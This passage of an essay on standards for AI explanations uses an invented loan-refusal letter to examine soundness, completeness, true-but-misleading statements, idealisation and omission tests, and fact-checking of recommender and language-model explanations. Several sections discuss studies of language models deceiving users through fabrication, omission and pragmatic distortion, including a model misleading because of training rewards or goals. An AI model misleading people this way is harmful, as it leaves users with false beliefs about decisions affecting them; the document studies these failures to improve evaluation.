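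To see how soundness and completeness affect mental models, Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender and tested it on 17 people without a computer science background. The program found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs by combining the results of 100 decision trees, which are sequences of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the actual trees, and the least sound replaced them with a single test on one feature. The researchers varied completeness by changing how much they disclosed, such as how many similar listeners they listed and whether they included a diagram of the whole process.

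They then scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements the person made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones. People given sound and complete explanations had three of the four highest scores, while those given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest. Complete but unsound explanations led to the second-best average score, but also to the three lowest ratings for trust. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. With only four or five people per version, the study is only weak evidence for this. The diagram appeared only in the two most complete versions, so the benefit may have come from the diagram rather than from completeness in general.

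Two of their observations matter more for a standard. Participants could barely tell soundness and completeness apart. They rated separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, and the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. A reader's judgment of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to what is wrong with it. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs.

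*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate XAI, questions whether soundness and completeness can be separated, and merges them into a single criterion called fidelity. This doubt has some basis, because an omission can lead to an error. Suppose a reviewer knows that the missed payment lowered the score by 5 points, treats C as the full account and uses it to predict the result. She gets 620 − 5 = 615, which is an approval, but the lender refused the loan. Still, a lender who wants to correct its letters needs the distinction, because it must add a sentence to C but replace the one in B.

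Writing about language models, Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that people reach a truthful understanding only if an explanation has high fidelity, is complete, and either fits their mental model or leads them to change it. Their argument is a thought experiment, and they report no data from readers.

In Sevastjanova and El-Assady's account, an applicant who receives D and is surprised by it may revise her idea of how lenders score people, or she may reject it and make up her own reason, which they call rationalization. If she receives B and believes it, she also ends up with a rationalization. If she distrusts B, she learns nothing but at least isn't misled. An incomplete explanation could lead to any of these results, because people fill in what is missing from what they already know.

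This standard is too demanding. Sevastjanova and El-Assady admit that complete explanations are difficult and sometimes impossible to produce, and even D would fail a strict reading. The requirement about mental models also makes the verdict depend on the reader's stubbornness, which the lender can't control. Used alone, that requirement would be dangerous, because B fits very well with the beliefs of an applicant who already worries about her income. Sevastjanova and El-Assady's more practical suggestion is to check from time to time what people have understood by asking them questions, and to change the explanation if they have misunderstood.

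### When readers take a highlight for a reason

People can draw wrong conclusions even from explanations that researchers accept as faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems that explain a decision about a text by highlighting some of its words. In a common design, a selector marks the words and a separate predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers call the highlight faithful because the predictor provably received nothing else.

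Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but expresses disappointment that it is so short. The system wrongly classifies the review as negative and highlights "disappointed", which a reader will take as the reason. But suppose the selector, which chooses the highlight, has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so that changing the country to Hawaii would make the result positive. It has also learned from people's highlights, which avoid giving a country as the reason, so it marks "disappointed" and the predictor returns "negative". The highlight meets the accepted definition of faithfulness, but the reader thinks the system made a harmless mistake about one word, when it actually penalised the review for mentioning Iran.

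A highlight could also carry information in a form no reader would think of. The selector might mark words near the start of a text for one answer and near the end for another, whatever the words were. To test this possibility, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions of the highlighted words alone. For one highlighting method, it predicted the system's decisions on a set of film reviews with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. On another dataset, its accuracy for the same method was barely above chance (33.45% against 33.33%). They add that a high score doesn't prove that the predictor uses the pattern. It shows only that the usual definition of faithfulness doesn't rule this out.

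Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to how people explain behaviour. We look for what caused an action, and we also attribute an intention to whoever acted, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". Someone who sees highlighted words likewise imagines how the system chose them, perhaps as a summary it made before deciding or as evidence it picked out afterwards. They call a faithful explanation "aligned" if the system behaves as the explanation's readers expect.

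Their remedy is to reverse the order, so that the predictor first decides from the whole text, the selector then marks some words, and a final check confirms that these words alone lead to the same decision. This works well on the loan example if we treat each deduction as a word. The postcode alone gives 575, a refusal, so it passes, but the missed payment alone gives 615, an approval, so the check would reject C. The check might not reject "disappointed" in the film review, because that word alone could well produce a negative result. Jacovi and Goldberg promise only that the highlighted words support the decision, not that they include everything behind it, so a reader who takes them for *the* reason can still be wrong.

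Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) extend the argument beyond highlights in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. Folk concepts are the everyday ideas people use to make sense of what others do. In the paper's example, a self-driving car with debris on its camera misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50, drives too fast, hits a bump and crashes into a wall. People naturally distinguish what the car "thought" (the limit is 50), what made it think so (the debris) and what affected the outcome without affecting its thinking (the bump). They also compare the crash with a case that turned out differently, such as a drive with a clean camera. If an explanation leaves out one of these, readers tend to supply it themselves.

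Suppose a program classifies a photograph of a cat as a carnivore, and a tool correctly reports that the program detected whiskers. The reader assumes that these were the cat's whiskers. If the program instead mistook long blades of grass in the background for whiskers, the reader will make bad predictions about other animals photographed in grass. The tool's report is accurate, but it omits which part of the image the program took for whiskers. Explanation D leaves a similar gap about the postcode, and the applicant will probably fill it with a guess.

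These examples are mostly invented, so they don't show how often readers misunderstand explanations. They do establish that a faithful explanation can leave someone with an incorrect mental model, because one clear case is enough to show that this is possible.

Jacovi and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that faithfulness is useful but not necessary for a successful explanation. They count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system don't contradict. The loan example suggests that they go too far. If most people in the penalised postcodes have low incomes, then B's story about income will correctly predict most of the refusals the applicant hears about. Her mental model may stay coherent for years, even though a raise won't get her the loan. Jacovi and colleagues do want readers to test their ideas by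 questioning the system, which would expose the error sooner, but an applicant who only receives a letter can't do that.

### Are readers too different from one another?

One reply to this is that a standard can't depend on what readers infer, because different readers infer different things. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves accept that people's expectations vary with the model, the task and the user, and Jacovi and colleagues call for more research on how different people build mental models. Nourani and colleagues cite an argument by Hind and others that no single explanation can be meaningful to everyone. If every wrong inference by any reader counted against the lender, no letter would pass. The lender also couldn't know before sending a letter whether it complied, whereas it can check the letter against its own model.

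The lender chose which facts to put in its letter and knows that the applicant will interpret them, which weakens any defence that it supplied only the facts and she drew her own conclusions. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) does offer some support for separating the facts from the conclusions, since it argues that evidence about a model has no inherent meaning until someone interprets it.

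The reply defeats a standard that guarantees every reader a correct mental model, but it is much weaker against one that covers only common and predictable mistakes. All 17 people who tried the music recommender made the same kind of mistake, despite their differences. Evans and colleagues already weight the possible readings of a sentence by how likely listeners are to adopt them. A judge could treat inferences the same way, by measuring what share of readers reach a given wrong conclusion and setting a limit on that share.

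A lender that knows of a common misreading can also guard against it. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations so that one compensates for likely misreadings of the other. For C, the lender could add that paying on time would not have changed the decision.

An evaluation can involve readers without measuring plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against asking people whether an explanation is good. A reviewer can instead check the letter against the model without consulting readers, and then ask readers a question whose answer can be checked against the model, such as whether this applicant would have got the loan if she had paid on time. Readers may reach their answers in different ways, but the correct answer is no for all of them.

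## When true statements mislead and when simplifications do not

An applicant who reads explanation C and decides that paying on time would have won her the loan has inferred something that isn't in the letter. In the 1960s, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners make such inferences. They assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, so they expect what she says to be true, relevant and sufficient for the purpose. If her words alone fall short of that, listeners fill in whatever would make the reply helpful.

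The applicant therefore expects the lender's one sentence to be enough to answer her question. It would be enough only if the missed payment decided the matter, so she concludes that it did. Grice called an unstated conclusion like this a conversational implicature.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. Explanation C misleads through what the applicant infers from it, so the lender could correct it by writing, "A missed payment lowered your score, but we would have refused you anyway." The error in explanation B is in what the lender said, so a similar addition would make the explanation contradict itself, as in "You were refused because your income is low, but your income played no part."

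Grice was writing about people who mean something by their words. But the applicant does the reasoning herself, so a program with no intentions can prompt that reasoning by printing C, as long as she reads the letter as a reply to her question.

Philosophers who separate lying from misleading, such as Jennifer Saul, draw the line in the same place, at what the speaker actually says. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses definitions from the philosopher James Mahon. Lying typically means asserting something false that you don't believe, and deceiving means intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. C is therefore not a lie, but it is deception if the lender chose it so that the applicant would blame herself and not ask about her postcode. B is a lie if the lender knows that its model ignores income, and otherwise a mistake.

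Rogers and colleagues (2017) call the active use of true statements to give a false impression "paltering". Paltering differs from keeping quiet. If the lender had replied, "We do not discuss individual decisions," it would also have withheld the postcode, but the applicant would have known that she was missing the reason. C withholds the postcode and leads her to believe there was a different reason.

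### Intention, effect or gap

Mahon's definition of deception depends on what the speaker intends, which is easy to establish in a few settings. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, study Avalon, a party game in which some players secretly work against the others. They count an agent as deceiving when, to advance its own goal, it intentionally leads a target to form or keep a belief the agent thinks is false. Their list of tactics includes "truthful misdirection" and "misleading emphasis", so a true statement can count as deception. They can apply this definition because they assign most of the simulated players a side and a tactic.

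Nobody tells a chatbot that explains loan decisions to use a particular tactic. Williams and colleagues point out that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions, or can assert anything in the relevant sense. Many explanations also mislead without anyone intending them to. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) traces deceptive explanations partly to technical limitations, readers' cognitive biases and organisations' priorities, and sorts them into intentional and unintentional kinds.

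An alternative is to define deception by its effect. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count outputs as deceptive when they "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs" in the people who receive them. Suppose a language model falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may have lacked good information, learned in training that agreeing with users is rewarded, or had a goal that the user's false belief would serve. The user reads the same sentence in each case, and Shi and colleagues would call it deceptive without first determining which explanation is right.

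Whether an explanation misleads also depends on which effect we measure. *How do I fool you?* (2019) looks at whether users who see an explanation trust a model they shouldn't. By that measure, C misleads nobody if the lender's model is trustworthy, even though the applicant misunderstands why it refused her.

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, proposes defining misleadingness as the extent to which the interpretation a message encourages diverges from the one the evidence and context warrant, whether or not the individual statements are true. This definition doesn't depend on the speaker's mind or any particular reader's. Yi's example is a social media post with accurate figures for US poverty under two presidents. The post encourages readers to credit Trump's policies with reducing poverty and blame Biden's for increasing it. That conclusion isn't warranted given the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes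 and the choice of poverty measure, which get little attention in the post.

The three definitions agree about a lender that picks C to hide the postcode and succeeds. They disagree about other invented cases:

| Case | Deceptive by intention? | Misleading by effect on this reader? | Misleading by the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender picks C to hide the postcode, and the applicant believes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
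| A program without intentions prints C, and the applicant believes it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The applicant once worked for the lender and sees through C | At most an attempt | No | Yes |
| The applicant misreads D and thinks paying on time would have been enough | No | Yes | No |

When a system's intentions are in dispute, only the effect and the gap are usable tests. Researchers can measure the effect, but judging by effect alone means blaming the lender for one careless reading of D and excusing C whenever the reader is an expert. Shi and colleagues partly avoid this problem with the word "systematically", which excludes a single odd reading. Judging by the gap gives better results in both cases, and a lender can check for it before sending the letter.

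The word "encouraged" is the weak point of Yi's definition, because someone has to judge what a message encourages people to think, and an annotator's guess about readers may be wrong. Asking a sample of readers what they concluded would be a good check, so the effect is useful evidence for the gap. The warranted interpretation can also be hard to settle. Anyone with the scoring model can work it out for C by subtraction, but Yi relies on professional fact-checkers for the poverty figures, and a supporter of either president may dispute their account.

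Intention still matters after a judge finds an explanation misleading. If a model misleads as a side effect of its training, Shi and colleagues suggest changing the training signal. If it misleads in pursuit of a goal, developers have to constrain the goal. A lender that chose C to conceal the postcode also deserves more blame than one that thought it was being tactful.

### Fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion

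Shi and colleagues sort misleading outputs by how they mislead. Fabrication is producing false content, omission is leaving out relevant true information, and pragmatic distortion is misleading with technically true statements through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. They also sort outputs into seven categories by what they mislead people about. Two of these, claims about the world and claims about the model's own reasoning, roughly match subject explanations and system explanations.

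Explanations A and B are fabrications, A about the applicant's record and B about the lender's reasoning. C is harder to classify. The lender omitted the postcode, but the omission misleads because the sentence about the missed payment seems to answer the question. C also fits two of Yi's six categories: omission or selective presentation, and unsupported inference.

The division is more useful for showing what researchers have neglected. Shi and colleagues examined 50 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. All 50 tested fabrication, but nine tested omission and only three touched on pragmatic distortion, which none made the main subject. A model can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still write letters like C. To test for omission, a benchmark designer has to specify what the model should have said, and to test for pragmatic distortion, they have to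 judge what readers will infer.

### Separate penalties for lying and deceiving

A regulator could fine lenders for making untrue statements, for causing false beliefs, or for both. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, study this choice with an economic model of a sender and a receiver. The sender knows more than the receiver and always gains when the receiver's estimate rises, as a job candidate gains when an employer thinks she is more able.

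The sender has to use a shared language that describes the facts imperfectly. For the job candidate, it might consist of grades and job titles, which track ability only roughly. Lying is the distance between the message she sends and the one the language prescribes. Deception is the distance between the estimate the receiver ends up with and the sender's own informed estimate. The sender chooses a report *r* to maximise:

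*P(r)* − (*c*/2)(*r* − *s* − *x*)² − (*e*/2)(*P(r)* − *E*)²

Here *s* is what the sender privately observed, and *x* is the error the language adds, so *s* + *x* is the literally truthful report. *P(r)* is the receiver's estimate after reading the report, and *E* is the sender's best estimate. The constants *c* and *e* set the size of the penalties for lying and deceiving.

Bertomeu and Cheynel assume that the receiver is rational, knows what the sender stands to gain and corrects for it. They also assume that the unknown quantities are normally distributed, that reports can be as high or low as the sender likes, and that both sides use linear rules. The receiver's estimate therefore rises by a fixed amount for each extra point in the report.

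Under these assumptions, the two penalties have opposite effects on how much the candidate exaggerates and how much the employer learns. When the penalty for lying goes up, she sticks more closely to her grades and job titles. She exaggerates less, but she also passes on whatever is misleading about them, so the employer learns less about her ability. When the penalty for deceiving goes up, she has a reason to correct for misleading grades, and her report becomes more informative. Because the employer then gives the report more weight, she gains more from exaggerating and does it more, but the employer expects the exaggeration and subtracts it.

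The table applies their equations to invented numbers. The sender knows the truth exactly, and the errors in the language have a mean of zero and the same variance as the truth. Remaining uncertainty is the receiver's variance about the truth after reading the report, compared with 1 before reading it.

| Penalty for lying (*c*) | Penalty for deceiving (*e*) | Average exaggeration | Share of language error passed on | Remaining uncertainty |
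|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 93% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 11% | 0.01 |

If there is no penalty for deceiving, a higher penalty for lying reduces exaggeration but doesn't improve the receiver's knowledge, because the sender passes on all of the error in the language. If there is some penalty for deceiving, reducing the penalty for lying almost to zero makes the report almost fully informative, but the exaggeration grows without limit and the sender's losses become ruinous. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that, if the two penalties are separate, the sender can reveal nearly everything with the smallest loss when the penalty for deceiving is very high and some literal untruth is tolerated.

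We can apply the two distances to C with an invented example. Before the letter arrives, the applicant thinks there is a 30% chance that paying on time would have got her the loan. After reading C, she thinks it is 80%. The lender knows the right figure is zero. Since C is literally true, the penalty for lying doesn't apply, however large it is. The penalty for deceiving depends on the squared gap between her belief and the lender's, which has grown from 0.3² = 0.09 to 0.8² = 0.64.

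Suppose the lender had instead written, "Your missed payment had no effect on your score." This is false, because the missed payment lowered her score by 5 points. But she would stop thinking that paying on time could have saved her application. If her belief in that fell to 5%, the squared gap would be only 0.0025. A regulator that penalised only lies would fine the lender for this sentence but allow it to send C.

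Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider an extra penalty on messages that are both untruthful and deceptive. If deceiving also carries a very high separate penalty, the sender's expected penalties can fall close to zero while the receiver still learns nearly everything. The extra penalty alone would not stop C, because it multiplies the two distances and C's distance from the truthful message is zero.

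The model is a poor guide to applicants in assuming that receivers are right on average. Such receivers could not all jump from 30% to 80% when the truth is zero. Rational applicants would know that lenders like to name a factor the customer can control, and would discount C. But someone who gets one refusal letter in ten years has no chance to learn this. The model does give a good reason to doubt that punishing only literal untruths will leave people better informed. Its conclusion that exaggeration is harmless to the receiver doesn't apply to people who don't know to expect it.

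### False statements that help people understand

Scientists regularly use falsehoods like the sentence about the missed payment having no effect. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its particles don't interact, although they do. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) calls intentional distortions like this idealisations. She argues that critics of explainable AI are wrong to reject a method merely because its explanations contain falsehoods, and asks which falsehoods are harmless.

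She contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption.

Sullivan explains the difference with the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory that a good idealisation isolates the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that don't. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles barely affect how a gas behaves. Physicists can check this by adding the interactions back in increasing detail and finding that each new term barely changes the result. The simple law has an advantage over the detailed one because it makes it clear what doesn't matter. At high pressure the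 interactions do matter, so physicists use a different law.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that a false account can be true enough to give real understanding. She holds that understanding something involves being able to use what you have grasped, for instance to draw conclusions and deal with new cases. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) applies her idea to opaque models. A physics student may hope to become an expert, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer who uses an AI model to become a computer scientist. An explanation can serve them well even if an expert would want a different one.

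An explanation isn't acceptable just because readers find it helpful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes two kinds of failed explanation: those that match the model but that no one can use, and friendly stories with little connection to what the model did. B is a friendly story, and an applicant who uses it to plan her next application will fail again.

The sentence "Your missed payment had no effect on your score" is better than B for this applicant because it gives her the right idea about her refusal. It would badly mislead someone who started at 647 points, because the missed payment would lower his score from 602, an approval, to 597, a refusal. It could also hurt this applicant later. Suppose each missed payment lowers the score by 5 points, and she moves to a postcode with no deduction and misses four more payments because she thinks they do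 no harm. Her score would be 595, and the lender would refuse her again.

The lender also does not need the falsehood. It could say "Your missed payment lowered your score slightly but did not affect our decision", which is true, nearly as short and at least as clear. An idealisation in physics is justified because it shows something that the accurate version obscures. A lender that can make the same point with a true sentence should do so, and most of the hard cases for a standard will therefore involve omissions.

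### When an omission is acceptable

Sullivan turns these ideas into a framework with four phases. The developer first decides what the explanation is for, then chooses a way of simplifying that suits this purpose. Next, the developer tests whether the simplification meets its own ideals, and finally checks that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits. A method fails if it falls short in any phase, or if the phases don't fit together.

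Sullivan considers three rules for the test. The first requires a simplified model to give the same output as the original for every input. Feature attribution methods such as LIME don't meet this requirement. In one comparison she cites, the best method approached 85% agreement with the original model, which would leave about one applicant in seven with an explanation drawn from a model that gave a different output for their case. Even perfect agreement wouldn't be enough, since two models can produce the same outputs in different ways.

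The second rule, elimination, requires the original model to make the same decision after a developer removes every factor that the explanation treats as irrelevant. This is much like Jacovi and Goldberg's check on highlighted words, and it likewise rejects C but accepts a letter that mentions only the postcode. The developer has to run this test separately for each decision.

Sullivan's third rule requires only that a test hold with a high enough probability. That may be enough for a developer looking for bugs, but the applicant wants to know the actual reason she was refused, not just a probable one.

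Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP are at risk of failing as idealisations. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, so part of her case rests on indirect evidence from studies in which researchers manipulated models so that both methods hid the most important factor.

Elimination gives a clear answer to which omissions matter, a question Maes and colleagues left open, but it can pass an explanation that misleads. If the missed payment in the invented model also lowered the score by 45 points, as the postcode does, the applicant would score 620 − 45 − 45 = 530. A letter from the lender that mentioned only the missed payment would pass the test, because removing the postcode deduction would raise her score only to 575 and the lender would still refuse her. As with C, she would conclude from the letter that paying on time would have won her the loan. But the postcode deduction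 alone would still have left her at 575, too low for the loan.

In this version, the missed payment is enough to cause the refusal, but removing it isn't enough to reverse the decision. Elimination checks only the first point, while an applicant who wants to know what to change cares about the second. So the lender also has to remove the factor it plans to name and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the lender needs to say so in the letter.

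Explanation D passes both tests for the question "What decided my case?", but would be inadequate if she asked whether the lender's model was fair. Sullivan accepts that one explanation may have to serve several purposes, but warns that this makes success considerably harder. Counterfactual explanations have the same difficulty, because someone has to choose which of the many possible changes to show. This is so even if, as their supporters say, these explanations cannot be false because they come from the original model.

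Her last phase deals with what readers know about the simplification. Physicists know where the gas law stops working, but a loan applicant lacks the background to judge an explanation's limits. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) likewise compares most explanation methods to approximate scientific models. It argues that they can be very informative to people who understand where they apply, but that explanations of single decisions may give false assurance. A lender could partly address this concern by stating how far its explanation applies, as Maes and colleagues ask of recommender systems.

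Some omissions are acceptable even though the missing fact would matter to the reader. Williams and colleagues imagine a model that conceals the home addresses of public figures, and another that withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Both models should probably keep withholding this information. Williams and colleagues suggest asking how much the omission harms the person, whether it is for her own protection, whether she has a right to the information, and what she would normally expect to be told. C is bad for the applicant on every count, since the missing fact is about her own case and the omission protects only the lender.

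A lender might still have a good reason to keep a decisive factor secret, for example if it came from a fraud check that criminals could learn to evade. That would justify silence about the check, but not C. The lender could write, "Your missed payment did not decide this, and we cannot tell you what did." The applicant would be frustrated but have no reason to think that paying on time would have got her the loan.

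## Checking the facts stated in explanations

A false statement like the one in explanation A is easier to measure than the other failures because an evaluator can look it up. Evaluators usually break a text into single claims and check each one. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes one such method, FActScore, which researchers typically apply to narrow tasks such as short biographies.

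Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, adapt the method to explanations of why someone would like a product. In one example, a buyer reviewing a sweater mentions that it was a gift and praises the brand, but the reference includes only the three statements about the sweater itself: the design is cute, the material feels cheap and the size is accurate.

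Suppose a recommender had written, "You'll like this sweater because it has a cute design, runs true to size, feels luxurious and washes well." (This explanation is invented.) An evaluator splits it into four statements, looks for each one in the reference and finds two. Two numbers summarise the result:

Precision = supported statements ÷ all statements in the explanation = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

Recall = reference statements the explanation covers ÷ all reference statements = 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 67%

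An evaluator needs both precision and recall, because a program can get high precision by leaving most things out. An explanation that mentioned only the cute design would have 100% precision but 33% recall. Precision also counts "feels luxurious" and "washes well" as equal errors, although the buyer contradicts the first and doesn't mention the second.

### Fluent but unsupported

Kabongo and Guigue tested six programs that write explanations like this, using Amazon reviews from five product categories. For each category they listed ten topics, such as fit and material for clothes. They then had the language model Llama 3 extract every statement on those topics from each review, about five on average, and mark each statement as positive, negative or neutral. A fixed rule joined the statements into a reference paragraph, which began "The user would appreciate this product because" and then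 listed any dislikes. A later version of Llama judged whether the reference supported each statement in a program's explanation, and whether the explanation covered each statement in the reference.

Average precision ranged from 4.38% (the worst program on toys) to 32.88% (the best on sports goods). Recall ranged from 0.27% to 29.86%. Yet the same explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Identical texts score 1.

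A similarity measure rates "the material feels cheap" and "the material feels luxurious" as close because they share most of their words and are about the same thing, which helps explain the gap. Kabongo and Guigue conclude that the programs use the right vocabulary and phrasing while making claims that the reviews don't support. Their template probably widened the gap, since a program that has learned the template produces text that resembles the reference regardless of what it says about the product. XRec, a program that runs on Llama 2, had some of the lowest similarity scores but the highest precision in four of the five categories. *Response drift across frontier large language models* found a related problem in a comparison of chatbots. The differences in fidelity that human evaluators saw were up to 28 times larger than those shown by automated similarity measures.

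Kabongo and Guigue also scored the explanations a second way, with a smaller program that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The scores were low again, but the ranking changed. For mobile phones and accessories, XRec had the highest precision by the first method (32.29%) and the lowest by the second (10.36%). An older program, NRT, went from lowest (11.07%) to highest (24.80%). One reason may be that NRT can get credit for a few statements that are common in reviews of almost anything. The study is good evidence that all six programs did badly, but it doesn't show which was best.

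The second method also gave a score for contradiction: the probability that one statement implies another, minus the probability that the two conflict. XRec's average was below zero in four categories, which Kabongo and Guigue take as a sign that it sometimes contradicts the reviews. This score is hard to interpret because the formula keeps only each statement's best match in the reference. "Feels luxurious" should get about 0 for being unrelated to the cute design, and its conflict with "feels cheap" would not affect the score. Averages below zero may therefore mean that the program often mistakes unrelated sentences for conflicting ones.

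All six programs are old by current standards. Two date from 2017 and Llama 2 from 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a chatbot would write today.

### What a missing statement means

A precision of 32.88% does not mean that two thirds of the statements were false, because a review contains only what one buyer wrote down. The sweater may wash very well, and a manufacturer's label could confirm it. The programs also had to explain each product without seeing the review used to evaluate them, so their scores partly measure how well they guessed what the buyer would mention. A buyer's silence about washing would not help a judge looking for negligent falsehoods, who would need evidence that a statement was likely to be false.

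Support from a review doesn't guarantee that a statement is true either. If the buyer misjudged the size, a program that repeats the mistake gets a perfect score.

An evaluator can draw different conclusions depending on what they check an explanation against. Product specifications can show whether a claim about the product is true, while a review shows whether one buyer agreed with it. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) uses REASONER, a dataset in which consumers reported their own reasons for individual choices. These reports are better evidence of why people liked something, but they don't show why a recommender picked it.

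### True of the film but wrong for the viewer

Checking explanations against even a perfect reference for the product misses some bad ones. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, imagine someone who watches light-hearted, comforting films. A recommender suggests an acclaimed prison drama with themes of hope and redemption, but the explanation praises its realistic depiction of suffering. The film does depict suffering, so a fact-checker would approve the explanation, even though the viewer has been avoiding such films for that reason.

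Wang and Liu call this a preference-inconsistent explanation and measure it separately from factual error. Their factual error rate is the share of features in an explanation that the item doesn't have. Their preference error rate is the share that the user has given no sign of liking. A feature passes the preference test if the user praised it in an earlier review, or if it is close enough in meaning to the average of everything the user praised. They measure closeness by the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the words. The maximum similarity is 1, and they set the cut-off at 0.4.

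The PURE paper compares its own system with six others, all running on the same language model. One of the six, G-Refer, retrieves facts from a database before it writes.

| Data | G-Refer, factual errors | G-Refer, preference errors | PURE, factual errors | PURE, preference errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 11.2% | 45.5% | 9.8% | 16.8% |
| Films and TV | 9.5% | 31.5% | 8.2% | 14.5% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 18.6% | 55.2% | 7.3% | 12.1% |

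On books, the other five systems had factual error rates of 29.5% to 44.5%, so looking things up greatly reduced G-Refer's factual errors. But their preference error rates were 42.1% to 58.1%, and G-Refer's 45.5% was hardly better. Most of the facts it retrieved were correct, but many did not match the reader's preferences.

PURE selects the facts before writing an explanation. It looks for chains that connect things the user liked to the recommended item, and discards those that are generic or don't fit the user. When Wang and Liu restricted it to the item's own attributes, factual errors on books fell slightly, to 9.1%, but preference errors doubled to 34.5%, so a developer who checked only factual errors would have chosen the worse version.

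The preference measure is rough because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so cosine similarity may score "slow plot" as close to the "fast plot" that a reader praised. To test the measure, Wang and Liu had 15 graduate students compare 450 pairs of explanations, one by PURE and one by G-Refer, and pick the one that fitted the user's tastes better. The measure matched the students' majority choice on 74.5% of pairs for films, 80.4% for books and 84.2% for Yelp. But if the students usually picked PURE, a measure that always scored PURE higher would often have matched their choices too. The test is therefore better evidence for the measure's comparison of the two systems than for its result on any single explanation.

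Wang and Liu describe preference alignment as a dimension of faithfulness, but their measure compares an explanation with the user's tastes rather than with the recommender, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility. If the recommender had chosen the prison drama for its depiction of suffering, the jarring explanation would be the faithful one, and it would show the viewer that the system had misjudged her tastes.

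Some preference-inconsistent explanations contain a false claim about the user. G-Refer recommended the novel *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine* to a reader of *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* "because you enjoy contemporary stories about young women facing challenges at work". Neither of those books is contemporary. A checker that compares the explanation only with the new novel's record would miss this error.

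### Factual errors by recent models

The best recent figures come from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), in which language models were asked to name the writer of an anonymous text and explain the answer. These are subject explanations, because they give evidence from the text that the answer is right. The researchers took 20,000 explanations of who wrote the peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, 5,000 each from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

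Argon extracted the claims that someone could check outside the review, then checked 5,477 of them with Google Search. It found supporting evidence for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess and contradicting evidence for 161, or about 3%. The remaining 61 lacked enough evidence either way.

An error rate of three per cent is low, but it covers only a small part of what the models wrote. The explanations contained 107,645 observations, which yielded 8,448 checkable claims. Most of the other observations described the review or speculated about the reviewer. Argon also checked its own explanations along with those of the other models, and it may miss mistakes it tends to make. Desai and colleagues do not report a separate error rate for each model.

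An explanation can also be factual when the answer is wrong. On a different collection of public texts, including stories, papers and Reddit comments, the same four models named the correct author only 5.4% to 16.9% of the time. If their explanations there were about as factual as those for the conference reviews, the models were mostly supporting wrong names with true statements.

AI explanations contain more errors on harder subjects. For *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decision-making, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 questions on organic synthesis. Two experts reviewed only the 266 answers that an automated scorer had given less than full marks, and found at least one error of evidence interpretation, causal reasoning or experimental choice in 159 of them. Many of these errors are bad inferences from the evidence, which a program that looks up isolated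 facts could easily miss.

Small error rates add up over a long explanation. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false and the errors are independent, an explanation with ten statements has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). Evaluators should therefore report errors per explanation as well as per statement. OpenAI reported both for ChatGPT conversations when it released GPT-5 in 2025. With web browsing on, 12.9% of the claims by the older GPT-4o were incorrect, and 20.6% of its responses contained a major incorrect claim. The figures for GPT-5's reasoning version were 4.5% and 4.8%. OpenAI was evaluating its own products, and both models are now out of date.

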